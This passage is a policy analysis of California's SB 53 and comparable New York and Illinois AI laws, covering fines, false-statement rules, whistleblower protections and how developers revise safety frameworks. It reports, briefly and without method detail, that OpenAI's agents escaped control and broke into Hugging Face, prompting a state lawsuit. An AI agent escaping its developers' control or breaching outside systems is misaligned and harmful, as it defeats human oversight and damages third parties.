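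### One enforcer and a small fine

A large developer faces a civil penalty under SB 53 if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, or makes a false statement the act prohibits. The size of the penalty depends on how serious the violation is. As in California, attorneys general enforce the New York and Illinois laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
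|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for a later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Highest maximum as a share of the smallest covered company's revenue | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Most of the companies these laws cover have revenue far above the $500 million threshold. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, or $1 million every 90 seconds. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, according to press reports, or $1 million roughly every 40 minutes.

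The total could be higher than these figures suggest, because California's limit applies to each violation and the act doesn't explain how to count them. If a company promised ten tests before a release and ran none, the attorney general could argue for ten violations and the company for one. If the company had promised only "appropriate" testing, the court would have no specific tests to count.

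Money is also the only remedy SB 53 provides when a company violates its framework. No clause in the law lets a judge order the company to run the missing tests or withdraw the model, though the attorney general can still ask for such orders under other laws.

A single enforcer can apply a new law consistently, and it prevents competitors from using lawsuits to slow each other down or obtain each other's secrets. But if the attorney general is busy or unpersuaded, nobody else can bring the case. The Midas Project could publish its complaints about OpenAI but not take them to court, whereas opponents of a federal project can sue over its impact statement. The Legislature also barred cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

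Private groups have to find another legal route. On 12 November 2026, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to stop them from developing more advanced models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Even if the coalition wins, it can't collect SB 53's penalties.

### False statements and good faith

SB 53 also bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It bars large developers from making such statements about whether they have carried out or complied with their frameworks. Only large developers face SB 53's fine for breaking either rule.

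The ban could apply to a blog post or an interview, because it isn't limited to the documents that SB 53 requires. It also partly makes up for vague frameworks. Suppose a company's framework promises only "appropriate" testing, but an executive tells a newspaper that outside experts attacked the model for 200 hours and failed to get past its safeguards. If the experts actually spent 20 hours and got past them, the company may have broken the law even though its framework promised no particular amount of testing.

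The ban doesn't apply to a statement the company made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that tests its model carefully and reports that it can't help build a biological weapon should be protected if somebody later finds a way to make it help. A chief executive who sincerely believes the same thing but never asked for tests would have a weaker defence.

Without this protection, companies would have good reason to publish as little as possible, since many statements about what a model can't do turn out to be wrong. The word "reasonable" also brings SB 53 closer to the standard in the vetoed SB 1047, but only for what a company says, so a company can still take unreasonable risks if it describes them accurately.

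### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which its agents escaped control. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

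Bonta relies on two general laws. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He argues mainly that OpenAI assured people it kept its experiments under strict control when it did not. The second is public nuisance law, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the safety or comfort of a whole community. Governments have traditionally used it against polluting factories, for example. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet.

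The nuisance claim may be harder to win, because OpenAI can argue that it has fixed the problems and that no continuing danger remains for a court to remove. This is presumably one reason the alleged 80 or more incidents matter so much to the case, since they make the attack look like part of a pattern.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and he is also seeking civil penalties (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals.

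The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's cooperation. California Attorney General Bonta alleges that the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. If Bonta is right, officials can struggle to get a company's records even in a formal investigation after a famous attack. SB 53 gives them no easier way to obtain those records.

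The suit does not appear to include a separate claim under SB 53. The first page of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section on public nuisance, and Bonta does not mention SB 53 in his opening summary of the case. SB 53 could still support the Unfair Competition Law claim, because a business practice can be "unlawful" under that law if it violates another statute.

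The omission is striking because Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which sounds much like the conduct SB 53 was meant to punish. But under SB 53, only the company's framework is enforceable. The framework may omit internal rules on how to isolate a test or respond to an alert, and if it describes them loosely, a breach would be hard to prove.

The older laws are also more useful to the state. Bonta can seek court orders under them without showing any connection to catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, but California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person a company misled. Counted that way, misleading just over 400 people could bring a larger penalty than SB 53's maximum for one violation.

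When California wanted to change how a developer tests its models, it sued under laws it could have used before SB 53 existed. That isn't evidence that SB 53 is useless, because the state may have found material for its case in documents that companies now have to publish. The suit also isn't evidence that OpenAI kept to its framework.

### What insiders can report, and to whom

Employees often know about a broken promise long before officials do. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The report doesn't have to be correct, as long as the employee has reasonable cause to believe it.

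Some of these protections are strong. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A judge can grant temporary relief while the case continues, and an employee who wins may recover legal fees. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any whom a report accuses.

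But the act defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who trains models and notices that somebody has switched off a monitor may not qualify. Contractors do not qualify either, which could exclude people hired for a few weeks to attack a model's safeguards. California Assembly staff described the July 2025 version of the bill as protecting employees and contractors, but their September description mentioned only employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

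The title of that article goes too far, because SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place. That law protects other employees who tell the government about suspected violations, including violations of SB 53. The gap is in reports of danger that involve no violation. A vague framework can make it harder for insiders to come forward, because if a reckless release doesn't break the framework, an engineer outside the safety team may have no violation to report and may have to rely on weaker protection than a colleague on that team.

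SB 53's own protections also depend on whom the employee tells. They cover reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate, but not reports to journalists or outside safety evaluators.

Evaluators arguably belong on that list too. Suppose a company hires an outside team to test its safeguards, and one of its safety researchers tells the team about a weakness the company wanted to keep confidential. The company fires the researcher for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The researcher replies that talking to the evaluators was part of the job.

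Both could be right, because a company needs rules about who may share what with outsiders, and an employee can break those rules while doing useful safety work. But if the researcher told only the evaluators, SB 53's whistleblower clauses would probably not help, even though the act requires every framework to describe how the company uses third parties.

The researcher would be in a stronger position if they had also warned a manager about a serious catastrophic danger. If that warning contributed to the dismissal, the company would have to prove that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway, for legitimate reasons unrelated to the warning. Few employees are likely to study these distinctions before deciding whether to answer an evaluator's question frankly.

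### Learning from experience, or dropping a promise

A safety plan that nobody could change would soon be out of date, so SB 53 lets a large developer change its framework without asking permission. The law doesn't require the justification a developer publishes for a change to be a good one. A dishonest justification could break the rule on false statements, but it would be hard to prove that a company's stated reason was not its real one.

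The 30 days also leave it unclear whether a company can rely on a change before publishing it. Suppose a company's framework promises 100 hours of outside testing. On 1 March the company privately cuts this to five hours, on 2 March it releases a model after five hours of testing, and on 30 March it publishes the change. The attorney general could argue that the public version still bound the company on the day of the release. The company could reply that it had already changed its framework and published the change on time. A careful company would therefore publish the change before releasing the model.

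Anthropic and OpenAI have changed their voluntary policies several times since the start of 2025. These revisions give some idea of how companies use the freedom to revise, though not all of the documents are the companies' legal frameworks, and the 2025 changes came before SB 53 took effect.

| Date | Change | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | Strong competition between developers |
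| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk | It says other policies will deal with the problem |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more kinds of insider from the thieves its main security standard must stop | Eight days before it first applies the standard to a new model |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause if a model becomes dangerous before safeguards are ready, and promises regular risk reports | It says it can't make such commitments alone |
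| From August 2026 | OpenAI starts rewriting its safety rules | Its agents have broken into Hugging Face |

OpenAI's latest rewrite is the clearest case of a company learning from experience. Constantin reported that OpenAI was changing its rules because of the breakout. In "Managing frontier AI risk", OpenAI (November 2026) wrote that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that a model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff. A company should not have to wait for permission to adopt precautions like these.

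Anthropic's security change is harder to interpret. The company narrowed its promise just before it would have had to keep it, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research criticised the change at the time. But stopping a thief who already has authorised access to the systems that run a model is much more difficult than keeping outsiders out, and a company may discover how difficult only when it tries. An outsider can't tell from the timing alone whether Anthropic had learned that the old standard was unrealistic or had run out of time to meet it.

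The February 2026 change looks more like dropping a promise because it was burdensome to keep. Anthropic's main public reason concerned its competitors, and it did not claim to have found that pausing was unnecessary for safety. This doesn't make the decision irrational, since a careful company that stops while others continue may achieve little. The promised risk reports give outsiders more information about dangers, but they are a weak replacement for a promise to stop.

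SB 53 may not have required Anthropic to justify that change, because Anthropic had made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy and not in the separate framework it wrote for the act. Anthropic explained its decision publicly anyway. Another company could move an inconvenient promise from its SB 53 framework to a voluntary policy, publish one short justification for the move, and later drop the promise without any legal duty to explain.

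OpenAI's clause about competitors could be another way around the 30-day rule. To use it, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. But if a legal framework contained such a clause, the company could relax a safeguard without changing the document, so the rule would not apply.

OpenAI later brought persuasion back in its May 2026 legal framework as "harmful manipulation", one of four risks named in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. This suggests that naming a risk in official rules makes it harder for a company to stop addressing it.

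### Ways to limit revisions

The simplest improvement would be to require a company to announce and explain any weakening of its framework 30 days before the change takes effect. The company could still strengthen the framework immediately. Critics, employees and officials could then object to a weakening while the old version still applied. Companies and the state would sometimes disagree about whether a change weakened the framework, since replacing a long, poor test with a short, good one could look like a reduction. In unclear cases, the company could give notice to be safe.

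A notice requirement alone wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from changing its security standard, because the company could have announced the change a month earlier. A stronger rule would keep the old promise in force for any model the company had already begun to test. The company then couldn't lower a danger threshold's requirements after seeing that a model had crossed it. But it might have to keep using a test it knew was faulty until the next model. A legislature could allow exceptions if an independent reviewer agreed that the evidence supported the change.

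The state could also set a minimum that every revised plan must meet. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026) recommended that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards, and that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The proposed power to order an emergency shutdown would also be much stronger than the power to seek a $1 million fine.

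A minimum standard would also help with Anthropic's complaint about acting alone, at least among developers subject to California law. If every developer had to pause under the same conditions, a careful company would lose less by keeping its promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested a similar approach for a federal law, in which agencies would turn the industry's best voluntary commitments into standards. A company would then have to meet those standards even if it removed the commitments from its own policy.

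Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the January after they pass. A standard passed in 2027 would normally start in January 2028. To act sooner, the Legislature would need a two-thirds vote for an urgent bill or some other route, such as the state budget.

### Whether federal law has displaced the state laws

No federal measure has displaced the three state laws. SB 53 gives way to any federal law that overrides it, but Congress has not passed one. A comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress in mid-November 2026, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026). The White House Accord is voluntary and can't cancel a state statute.

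The Justice Department has a task force that targets state AI laws, including California's. It can ask a court to strike down a law but can't repeal one itself. A binding safety standard might face a stronger legal challenge than SB 53's publication requirements, because it would restrict what companies do rather than only require them to explain it.

The federal government could also limit SB 53 through its contracts with developers, because the act doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with one. If an agency bought a model for secret work under a contract that barred the company from disclosing its risk assessments, the company could argue that it no longer had to send California a summary of them. The exception covers only the conflict, so the company would still have to follow the rest of its framework.
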